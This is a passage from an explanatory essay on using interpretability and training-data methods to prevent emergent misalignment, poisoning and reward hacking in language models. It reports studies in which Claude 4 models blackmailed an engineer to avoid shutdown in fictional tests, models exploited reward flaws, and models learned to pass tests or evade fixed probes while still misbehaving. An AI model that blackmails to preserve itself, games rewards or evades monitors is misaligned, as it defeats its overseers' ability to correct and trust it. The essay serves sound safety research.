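Wang and colleagues also mixed bad examples into good data in different proportions. When only 5% of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. At higher proportions, the score also rose. They propose using such features as an early warning of misalignment.

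Dubiński and colleagues later found that a model trained on data containing 5% insecure code already misbehaved if the prompt asked for answers formatted as code. This makes the result more credible, since the feature may have revealed existing misbehaviour that the standard questions missed. But better questions would also have revealed it, without an autoencoder. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that brought it out.

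The repair they tested didn't require any knowledge of the model's features. Training the misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to about 0.1%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more doubtful about such quick recoveries. They trained an open model alternately on harmful and safe financial advice, and it seemed to recover almost at once and then resist further harmful training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the model misaligned again. They worked mainly with one model, so this doesn't refute the OpenAI result, but it shows how easily the effect of a superficial property of the data can be mistaken for a change in the model's character.

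### From features to documents

If the villain persona was there before fine-tuning, it presumably came from the pretraining data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for its source. They found similar features in four open models and confirmed by steering that these could cause misalignment. In one model, steering with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. Many were about fictional villains, domination or manipulation, and came from sources such as fan pages and opinion blogs.

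They also tested whether such documents could cause the behaviour. When they fine-tuned models on the human-written texts, each preceded by a suitable question, the models gave few misaligned answers unless they also became incoherent. But when they fine-tuned on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same documents, one model gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers inspired by random documents. So the content mattered, but a document could strongly activate a feature without being enough to teach the behaviour.

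It is unclear whether the synthetic text worked because of its question-and-answer format or because a model had written it. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the format was responsible. Fine-tuning on human-written chemistry answers from Stack Overflow made their models broadly misaligned, and the most downvoted answers did more harm than the most upvoted ones. Vetter and colleagues found text that resembles the villain, but they do not know whether the villain came from it, because they did not have the models' real pretraining data and could not afford to repeat pretraining without the suspicious documents.

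### Estimating the effect of one example

A developer can measure a training example's effect by retraining the model without it and comparing the results. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million runs. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the effect of each removal without retraining. Koh and Liang popularised them for neural networks in 2017, in the same paper where they altered a training picture.

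The simplest case is a model that fits a single number, θ, to the data 1, 2 and 6. If the loss for each data point x is ½(θ − x)², the best fit is the mean, 3. The gradient for each point is θ − x, so at θ = 3 the three gradients are 2, 1 and −3. They add up to zero, which is why the fit stays there. Without the 6, they would add up to 3, and the fit would move down until they balanced again. The distance depends on the curvature of the loss. Each point contributes a curvature of 1, so the total is 3, and the influence function gives

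change in θ ≈ gradient of the removed example / total curvature = −3 / 3 = −1

This puts the new fit at 2, but refitting to 1 and 2 gives their mean, 1.5, which is a shift of −1.5. The formula underestimates the shift because it divides by the curvature of all three points, including the 6 that was removed. Dividing by 2, the curvature of the remaining points, gives the right answer.

The formula describes what happens when an example counts for slightly less, and extends that trend in a straight line to complete removal:

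| Weight given to the 6 | Fit according to the formula | Fit after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 2.40 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

With 1,000 data points, removing one would take away only a thousandth of the curvature, so the error would be negligible. The error becomes large again when someone removes a third of the data at once, and developers usually want to remove whole groups of examples.

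For a network, the same idea gives

effect of removal on a behaviour ≈ slope of the behaviour × inverse curvature × gradient of the removed example

The behaviour could be the log-probability of a certain answer, and its slope is how much that log-probability changes with each weight. With many weights, the curvature is a table with an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store, so researchers have to approximate it. They also stop training large networks before reaching a minimum, so the gradients do not sum to zero as 2, 1 and −3 do. Retraining may also lead to quite different weights, which researchers cannot predict from the curvature around the old ones.

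### What a run owes to an example

Even perfectly retraining a model without an example would show only what happens when that example is left out, not how much the original run learned from it. People often confuse these two questions.

Suppose two documents contain the same fact, and a training step on either one closes 90% of the gap between the model's score on that fact and a perfect score of 1. The first document raises the score from 0 to 0.9 and the second raises it from 0.9 to 0.99, so the first contributes ten times as much in this run. But if a developer retrained without the first document, the second would raise the score from 0 to 0.9. Removing either document lowers the final score by 0.09, so by that measure they are equally important.

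A developer who wants to clean a dataset needs to know the effect of removing documents. Someone who wants to know when a behaviour emerged, so they can intervene at that point next time, needs the history of the training run. The example also shows why scores for single documents can mislead, since removing both documents would lower the result by 0.99, more than five times the sum of their separate effects.

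Developers can't know a training example's effect before choosing the rest of the data, because the effect can depend on what else the model trains on. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that harmful examples with little effect on their own could create a hidden trigger for bad behaviour once the researchers added clean, contrasting examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave identical fine-tuning to two models that had previously trained on different documents about intended behaviour, and the models ended up with different values.

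### Attribution in language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature layer by layer. The resulting scores estimate how a trained network would shift if one text counted slightly more or less while the network stayed close to its current state. For small models, the most influential texts often just shared words with the model's answer, while for the largest models they were more often related in theme and were sometimes in another language. These results gave an early view of how generalisation changes with model size. Grosse and colleagues did not retrain the large models without the influential texts, and they did not intend the scores to forecast the results of full retraining.

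In *MAGIC* (2025), Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom estimated the effect of removing training data much more accurately. They held the model's starting weights and the order of the data fixed, and calculated how changing the weight given to each example would affect every later training step and the final model. When they removed small portions of the data and repeated the run, the results matched their estimates almost perfectly, while estimates from earlier methods often correlated only weakly with the actual results. However, the method takes more computation than repeating the run, and it covers only one measured behaviour at a time. They tested how accurate the estimates were, but not how much a developer would gain by acting on them.

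Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri (April 2026), does measure that gain on a flaw that nobody had planted. Ai2's OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights had refused harmful requests that came with an instruction about format, such as "no more than 50 words", but it learned to comply with them during a stage of post-training. That stage used 378,000 pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer the accepted answer in each pair to the rejected one.

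Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts that the earlier model refused and the later one answered. They fed both responses to the earlier model, subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful response, and averaged the differences to get a direction for the bad behaviour. For each training pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one. They then ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of this difference matched the direction for the bad behaviour. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with an explicit or demeaning request and the rejected one refused.

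They then changed the data and trained again:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not lower scores on mathematics, following instructions or answering harmless questions, but swapping the answers slightly lowered the mathematics score. This is good evidence that looking inside a model can lead to better training data. When the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, the probe also did better than a gradient-based method and a language model that judged toxicity by reading the data. However, both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs.

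Goodfire emphasises that ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, compared with $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. But the $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To build it, the researchers generated 8,000 harmful prompts, sampled 100 answers to each under several conditions and had a model score them all. A difference of a few hundred dollars also matters little to a company that trains large models, unless its dataset is many times bigger.

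The use of fast probes has some theoretical support. *Concept Influence* (Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of influence functions that measures an example's effect on an internal concept instead of a single answer. It shows that simple probe methods are first-order approximations to this measure, and that they perform competitively when filtering a real post-training dataset while running 20 times faster.

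### When removing the data changes nothing

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried the same strategy on a wider range of behaviours. They fine-tuned a later OLMo model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven habits that appeared, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random.

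The phrase about valid feelings is the most puzzling case. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like it, yet the model used it just as often after the researchers removed the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for it. Deleting all the bold type from the training data did not stop the model from using bold either. All the habits except refusal still appeared to some extent when the researchers trained the model only on coding problems.

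Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits as part of an assistant character during mid-training. Almost any examples of an assistant at work could then bring out the whole character. This resembles the explanation of emergent misalignment, except that the character is harmless. If they are right, no small group of fine-tuning examples is responsible, so even a perfect ranking of the examples would not find one.

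The exception was refusing harmful requests, which the model did less often after filtering removed the relevant examples and more often once they were put back. This fits Goodfire's success, because the flaw in OLMo 2 was also about when to refuse. Attribution seems to work best when a limited set of examples teaches something that the rest of the data does not.

To check that their methods worked at all, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which made the model misaligned. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove:

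| Method | Share of the risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 71% | 12.2% |
| Change in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading the data | 97% | 0% |

Influence functions took the most computing time and did little better than chance. The method based on changes in activations caught slightly fewer of the risky examples but halved the remaining misalignment, so it matters which risky examples a developer removes. Having a language model read the examples worked best. Risky financial advice is easy to recognise, though, and data that looks innocent would be harder to identify by reading.

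### Finding good data by testing

Anthropic took a different approach when its Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional tests. In one test, a model acting as an agent could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on many datasets and compared their behaviour, without using interpretability tools.

They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in. This lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger dataset of this kind (85 million tokens) lowered it to about 1%.

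They got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. These conversations look much less like the test, because the model faces no dilemma of its own. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour than the models trained on imitations of the test. Kutasov and colleagues tried leaving out one step at a time when producing this data. The last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, mattered most. Without it, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

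In another experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about that statement and on stories of AIs behaving well. The stories did not have to be about blackmail.

Data attribution would have had trouble finding these solutions, because it ranks the examples a developer already has. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools. Ranking the chats would not have revealed what was missing, so people had to guess what data might fill the gap and then test it.

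Behavioural tests have a weakness too, because a model can learn to pass them without behaving well in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers noticed this because they kept other tests separate from the training data.

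Kutasov and colleagues' approach was practical because each trial was a short fine-tuning run. Nobody could compare dozens of full-size pretraining datasets this way, so attribution would be more useful there, although researchers also have the least evidence that it works at that scale. Kutasov's team says they don't fully understand why their methods work, including why documents teach Claude its principles better than chats do, and that this limits how well they can predict the effects of the same data in new settings.

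## Using interpretability to change what a model learns

Removing an example from the training data also removes anything useful the model would have learned from it. A developer who deleted McGrath's arithmetic texts to get rid of their pirate voice would lose the arithmetic too. McGrath wants interpretability tools to let developers choose which lessons a model learns from a text during training.

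### Taking a gradient apart

To choose between lessons, a developer has to see what a text would teach. In the Goodfire essay, McGrath runs a pirate text through a model and calculates how the loss would change if each activation at a given point in the network rose a little. This is a gradient for activations instead of weights. He then compares it with the named features of a sparse autoencoder. For a feature with strength f and direction (d₁, d₂, …), the score at one token is

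score = f × (gradient₁ × d₁ + gradient₂ × d₂ + …)

The feature's score for the text is the average over its tokens.

Suppose there are only two activations and the gradient at some token is (−0.4, −0.3). An arithmetic feature has direction (1, 0) and strength 2, so it scores −0.4 × 2 = −0.8. A pirate feature has direction (0, 1) and strength 3, so it scores −0.3 × 3 = −0.9. Both scores are negative, so strengthening either feature would lower the loss, and an ordinary update will tend to strengthen both. In McGrath's real example, the text also promoted features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases beginning with "So". He calls the method "somewhat hacky", and it can score only the features the autoencoder has found.

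The obvious next step is to delete the pirate part of the gradient and keep the rest. McGrath says this eventually fails if the data require the concept, because training finds another way to express it. A small example shows why. Let a model's tendency to talk like a pirate be a + b, where a comes from the direction that researchers have labelled and b from everything they have not. The texts are all in pirate speech, so the loss is

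½(1 − a − b)²

If both parts start at 0, ordinary training raises each to 0.5. If the researchers delete the gradient for a, a stays at 0 and b rises to 1. The model ends up talking like a pirate just as much, but training takes twice as long. The researchers might think they had succeeded, because the labelled direction shows nothing.

McGrath calls the alternative "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation, the calculation that produces the gradients). He names four methods that influenced his approach: gradient routing, concept ablation fine-tuning, preventative steering and patterning.

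### Choosing where a network stores a lesson

Gradient routing lets the network learn the unwanted material but confines it to a part that developers can delete. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies gradients by a mask that depends on the training example. In the simplest case, a mask of 1 lets an example change a given part of the network and a mask of 0 prevents it.

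They tested this by training a language model with 28 million weights from scratch on children's stories. They wanted a model that could not handle stories about forests, which made up 20% of the data. They added neurons to some layers and directed most of what the model learned from selected words in forest stories into those neurons. After training, they deleted the neurons and trained the model briefly on the other stories, which repaired some of the damage.

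Filtering out the forest stories is simpler, and it worked very well when the researchers had labelled all of them. When they had labelled only some, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to "absorption", in which the extra neurons, once they can predict labelled forest stories, also help predict unlabelled ones. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. In another model, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single activation, but the words most closely associated with it came to include "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

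Routing made the model worse on the other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of data routed. In a model with 700 million weights, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen neurons at first damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a brief repair and some retraining on two biology texts, the increases were 0.18 on hazardous biology texts and 0.03 on web text.

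Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this damage by masking the gradients of weights instead of activations. They trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. They compared this method with two data filters, one that dropped articles classified as biology and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given loss on general topics, the model trained with masking was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. Masking took about 5% to 6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same loss on general topics.

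Routing can limit what a model learns from unlabelled data. Shilov and colleagues used it to try to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The finished model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. This leakage from the unlabelled text also shrank as models grew, but the largest model in that comparison had only 64 million weights.

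Routing can also help when a reward is unreliable. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, but labelled only some attempts with which one it had reached. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when the reward could detect them and to seek them out when it could not. Routing the two behaviours to separate parts of the network, and using only the part for reaching the diamond, worked about as well with 5% of attempts labelled as the other methods did with six times as many. But *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), which applies the idea to models that exploit flaws in their reward, reports that routing can fail to remove the behaviour, because undetected exploits still earn a high reward and update both parts of the network. Useful skills may also end up in the part that developers delete.

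Gradient routing changes a network's internal structure without requiring anyone to interpret it. People label the data and choose which part of the network should learn from it, and training then develops the structure there.

### Hiding a concept or supplying it

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and others introduced in 2025, requires interpretation. Researchers first find directions in the model's activations that represent an unwanted concept, for instance by examining the features of a sparse autoencoder. During fine-tuning, they remove those directions both when the model produces its output and when the program calculates the gradients. They stop once training ends.

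According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT made emergent misalignment about ten times rarer in two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B. But researchers had to train autoencoders for each model and interpret their features by hand.

This probably works where deleting part of a gradient does not because the data did not require the concept. A model can learn to write insecure code without becoming a villain, although becoming one may be the easiest way to fit the data. If the villain concept is hidden, the model can still learn to write insecure code. There is no such alternative with pirate texts, because a model cannot predict pirate speech without learning it.

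*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a method that finds the direction automatically from the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. The method then alters the weight gradients instead of the activations, so the model can still use the concept where it is helpful.

Preventative steering does the opposite of CAFT and supplies the unwanted concept during training. Chen and others proposed it in 2025 along with persona vectors, directions that represent character traits. To find the vector for "evil", researchers have a model answer the same questions under an evil instruction and a helpful one, and subtract the average activations for the helpful answers from those for the evil ones. During fine-tuning, they add the vector to the model's activations:

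new activations = activations + α × persona vector

The researchers stop steering the model after training. In the pirate example, if they supply a pirate tendency of s during training, the loss becomes ½(1 − s − a − b)². With s = 1, the loss is already zero, so training doesn't change a or b, and the pirate voice disappears when the researchers remove s. If the steering is weaker, such as s = 0.6, the model would still learn a tendency of 0.4. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the same explanation, that with steering the model doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data.

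Inoculation prompting applies this idea without looking inside the model. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" during training and removes it afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) points out that this is easier to implement than steering because it changes only the prompt.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared these methods on the same tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of insecure code or bad legal, medical and security advice. A good method should prevent misalignment elsewhere but still let the model learn what the data teach, so they also measured how often it gave harmful answers in the field it had trained on. Another experiment used reinforcement learning to improve a smaller model's mathematics, which started at 66% accuracy. The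 first two columns of results are averages over the four datasets:

| Method during training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained field | Mathematics accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 90.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| Penalty for departing from the original model's answers | 1.6% | 19.2% | 87.7% |
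| 5% added safe data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 91.3% |
| 5% added safe data, chosen to counter misalignment | 1.0% | 36.3% | Not tested |

Steering prevented the most misalignment, and finding the steering vector took less than an hour on one graphics processor. But steering made the model worse at learning from two of the four datasets and much worse at learning from a third. It did severe damage in reinforcement learning, where even a weaker setting prevented any improvement in mathematics. This is probably because the model learns from its own attempts, which steering makes worse. Steering did no harm in ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks, and it raised scores on questions in Faroese from 42% to 49%.

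Adding selected safe data worked almost as well as steering, and the model still learned the narrow task. The researchers selected the data by comparing how well normal and deliberately misaligned models predicted each example, which required no knowledge of the models' features. So the best overall method in this comparison did not use interpretability.

The two methods that work from outside the model may leave more misalignment behind than these scores suggest. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on three datasets and found that it prevented misalignment on ordinary questions but not in every context. The model could still misbehave when given the training instruction again, or sometimes just a similar or opposite one. *ContextLift* (2026) describes a similar problem with added safe data, which can turn general misalignment into misalignment that depends on context. It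 treats this as a spurious correlation in the data and recommends adding examples of good behaviour in the same context.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared methods more broadly, using nine combinations of a wanted and an unwanted trait across several families of models. In one combination, the data taught a model to answer in French but also made it misaligned. On average, prompting and preventative steering struck a better balance than CAFT between suppressing the bad trait and keeping the good one. The researchers' own method did better still, although the uncertainty was large. They trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to produce the bad trait, attached it while the model learned the task, and then removed it. Their method also left fewer unexpected triggers for the bad trait than prompting did.

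Prompting did poorly when the original model could not or would not show the bad trait on request, as with hate speech or an unfamiliar cipher. CAFT did slightly better in these cases, preventative steering worked in two out of three, and the adapters worked in all three. Internal methods have an advantage, then, when there is no suitable prompt. But the adapters, like the chosen safe data, worked without anyone identifying a feature, so a developer would need a good reason to do the extra work of interpreting the model.

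### When two solutions fit the data equally well

One such reason could be that the data do not distinguish the right solution from a wrong one. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet use measurements of a network's internal structure to choose data that favour one solution. They calculate susceptibilities, which estimate how an internal quantity would respond if an example counted slightly more:

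change in internal quantities = susceptibilities × change in the weight of each example

A developer can choose the change on the left and solve for the one on the right.

Their first test used a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. They calculated which tokens were most closely linked to its induction circuit, which copies patterns from earlier in a text, and then trained new models, counting those tokens more or less heavily. Ignoring the tokens almost completely prevented induction heads from forming. Counting them four times made the heads form sooner, and models often ended up with three instead of the usual one or two. But the researchers needed an already trained model to calculate the token weights, so the method did not save them that first training run.

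In the second test, a network had to accept correctly nested sequences of brackets, such as "(())", and reject incorrect ones. The training data had no sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so the network could classify every training example correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. When two solutions have the same loss, singular learning theory predicts that the one with the smaller learning coefficient, λ, is more probable. This coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be set. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 in λ makes the solution with the smaller λ about 32 times as probable, ignoring smaller terms in the formula.

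Wang and Murfet looked for bracket sequences that would change this difference and added more of them to the data. Both rules gave the same answers on the added sequences. They trained 100 networks on each dataset, then measured how often the networks correctly rejected the sequences they had left out:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the sequences left out |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| With added sequences meant to favour counting | 0.4% |
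| With added sequences meant to favour nesting | 50% |

The method shifted the results in the intended direction both times, but not always for the intended reason. The sequences in the last row were supposed to favour nesting by raising λ for the counting rule. Instead they lowered λ for both rules, but more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a theory that describes very small ones. A developer who already knew about the two rules could instead have ruled out counting directly by adding a few correctly labelled sequences like "))((". Patterning would be more useful when nobody could supply such examples, but Wang and Murfet needed networks that had already learned each rule to work out which data to use.

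Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, deal with ambiguous data by changing the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + penalty × (effect of the unwanted concept on the output)²

The researchers distinguish relying on a concept from representing it. A program that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on it. In one experiment, water birds always appeared against water and land birds against land, so a classifier could tell them apart by the background alone. The pictures included no counterexamples, so filtering them could not have helped. When the classifier was penalised for relying on the background, accuracy reached its ceiling even on the worst-performing group of pictures. The researchers still had to know that the background was the problem, though in a test on chest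 X-rays they used a sparse autoencoder to automate the search for misleading concepts.

Their result on flattery is more relevant to chatbots. Some preference data make models flatter users through the combined effect of many examples rather than any single one. Fel and colleagues report that changing only the data or the loss failed to prevent this. They also report that penalising reliance on flattery reduced it in models with 7 to 32 billion weights and preserved their general abilities. This is among the best evidence so far that using a model's internals can achieve something simpler methods cannot. The work comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, so an independent replication would be particularly valuable.

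### A probe as the source of reward

Developers can also use internal signals in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning works well when a program can check an answer, as in mathematics, but checking the facts in a long answer is slow and expensive. A model's activations may offer a cheaper way to check whether a claim is true.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this idea to reduce hallucinations (false claims that a model presents as fact) in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They started with about 20,000 questions on subjects such as law and biology. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web to check the claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to find the claims and predict Gemini's verdicts.

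When a probe judged that a claim was probably false, the system asked Gemma to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes estimated whether the response had dealt with the error, and the reward was

reward = clarity × relevance × probe score

The probes read activations from an unchanged copy of the original Gemma as it processed each response. The model in training could raise its reward by writing different text, but it could not change how the copy represented a given text.

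The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of every 100 hallucinations from the original, the trained model avoided 10 without any corrections. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing prevented another 35, apparently by making it less likely to hallucinate afterwards. The corrections fixed the other 13 directly. The system achieved this result by generating 32 candidates for each correction and using the probes to choose among them.

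The most informative baseline is the original Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. It already had about 31% fewer hallucinations, so roughly half of the improvement did not depend on the new training. The 10% reduction without any corrections is the most relevant figure for judging how much the training changed what the model had learned.

The probes were still a useful source of reward. When the system chose among 256 corrections from the untrained model, the corrections chosen by the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than those chosen by Gemma scoring its own corrections in words. Computing rewards with the probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The $3,800 excludes the cost of using Gemini to label data for the probes. It is also unclear how good the model would be if it were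 trained using Gemini's verdicts directly as the reward.

Training had little effect on the model's other abilities. Scores on ten standard tests mostly changed by less than a point, although the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. The model also made as many factual claims as before, so the improvement did not come just from making fewer claims. But the monitoring caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the system handled 42% of those badly. The model may also have learned some of Gemini's mistakes along with its knowledge, and Gemini judged the final results too.

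Fel and colleagues have since used probes to discourage models from exploiting flaws in their rewards. This suppressed the behaviour while preserving honest performance on the task, and some of the effect carried over to another task.

### Whether training spoils the detector

If developers train a model until a detector no longer finds a problem, they may have fixed the problem or just made the detector useless. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz and others have objected to training on interpretability signals for this reason. The detector can become useless even if the model has no intention to deceive, because training favours any change that improves the score, whether or not it improves the behaviour.

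The damage could be serious even if training mostly works. Suppose a company trains 100 models, of which 20 would have a dangerous flaw, and has a detector that finds 90% of flawed models and never raises a false alarm. Suppose also that training against the detector would fix 15 of the 20 and leave the other 5 invisible to it:

| Use of the detector | Flawed models after training | Flawed models that pass the final check |
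|---|---|---|
| Final check only | 20 | 2 |
| Training and final check | 5 | 5 |
| Training only, with an equally good independent detector for the final check | 5 | 0.5 on average |

In this example, training against the detector makes the average model safer but lets more flawed models through. Such training would be worthwhile if there were a second detector that missed different flaws. If the second detector misses the same flaws as the first, all five flawed models will pass again.

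The objection also applies to McGrath's plan, although he wants to select what a model learns from each example rather than penalise a probe's score. Selecting among the named parts of a gradient may push the unwanted lesson into the unnamed parts. McGrath accepts that simple versions of probe training fail, but he gives two replies to the objection.

His first reply is to run the detector on the frozen copy. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he and his colleague Dan Balsam said the hope was that learning not to hallucinate would be easier for the model than evading the detector. Prasad and colleagues found some support for this. After training, their reward probes were about as good at choosing corrections when run on the trained model as on the frozen copy. The researchers caution that this could change with further training.

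Other experiments suggest that the results depend heavily on the training method. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that toxicity remained detectable after the model was trained to prefer one answer to another, but that ordinary fine-tuning against a probe made the probe less reliable. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a model trained against a fixed probe could reach a training loss of zero and still comply with harmful requests. Continually refitting the probes during training made the model less harmful and more honest, and new probes could still detect both properties afterwards.

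This doesn't necessarily contradict Goodfire's results, because the two teams froze different things. In the September experiments with a fixed probe, the model that the probe read kept changing. Prasad and colleagues froze both the probe and the model it read. Fel and colleagues found that using a frozen copy, rather than continually refitting the probes, made the trained models less harmful for the same usefulness and easier to monitor. When they instead let training adjust the activations directly to improve the probe's score, the original probe became much worse at detecting the concept, even where the bad behaviour had gone, though a new probe could usually still find it.

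Refitting a probe requires new examples with correct labels, so it is only partly reassuring. Developers can get these examples for toxic text or false claims, which other methods can identify, but they may not be able to get them for deception that a model conceals during tests. Toxicity and hallucination are therefore fairly easy tests of whether a detector still works after training.

McGrath's second reply is to keep separate tools for training and testing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for using interpretability as an independent check on finished models, and McGrath agrees that training on the same tools would put that independence at risk. Tools used during training must run constantly, so he suggests using ones that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders. He would save slower tools, which could include AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model,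 for a thorough examination before release.

McGrath also points out a weakness in this plan. Many tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent information, so a slow tool might miss the same things as a fast one. He is more hopeful about tools flexible enough to read many kinds of representation, but calls all such solutions hypothetical until researchers have tested them extensively. He and Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that their methods were immature and probably should not yet be used on the most advanced models.

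Experiments have not yet shown whether separate tools stay independent when training pressure is much greater or the model is much more capable. A harder test would start with models that have a hidden flaw. One team would train them using one set of tools. A second team would then examine them using tools held back from training, without knowing which models had the flaw or what it was. The test would need a control group trained by ordinary methods, because these can also teach a model to pass its tests without removing the flaw.

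## Whether networks built to be readable train as well

McGrath's plan is to add tools for reading an ordinary, opaque network. Developers could instead choose a design that people can read from the start, but a network built that way might train less effectively.

The best-known argument for readable models comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that courts and hospitals should use models people can interpret directly, instead of training a black box and then trying to explain it. She did not accept that such models are usually less accurate. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same view and adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

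Rudin's claim about accuracy is based mainly on tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as a defendant's age and number of past convictions. A short list of rules can use those columns directly. A single pixel or token means very little, so a network has to build its own features, which people struggle to read. Rudin also gave an example from computer vision, but her argument is much weaker for a model that writes essays or code.

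### Making neurons more selective

The experiments on selective neurons by Leavitt and Morcos tested one kind of readability directly. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (2020), they measured how strongly each neuron in an image network favoured one class of picture:

selectivity = (activity for favourite class − activity for other classes) / (sum of the two)

A neuron with an average activity of 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. A term added to the loss then made training either promote or discourage selectivity.

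Promoting selectivity lowered accuracy in all the networks tested. Discouraging it did little harm, and in one network trained on small images it raised accuracy by more than 2%. But selectivity is a narrow kind of readability. A neuron that detects wheels is easy to understand, yet it scores low on selectivity because it responds to cars, bicycles and lorries alike.

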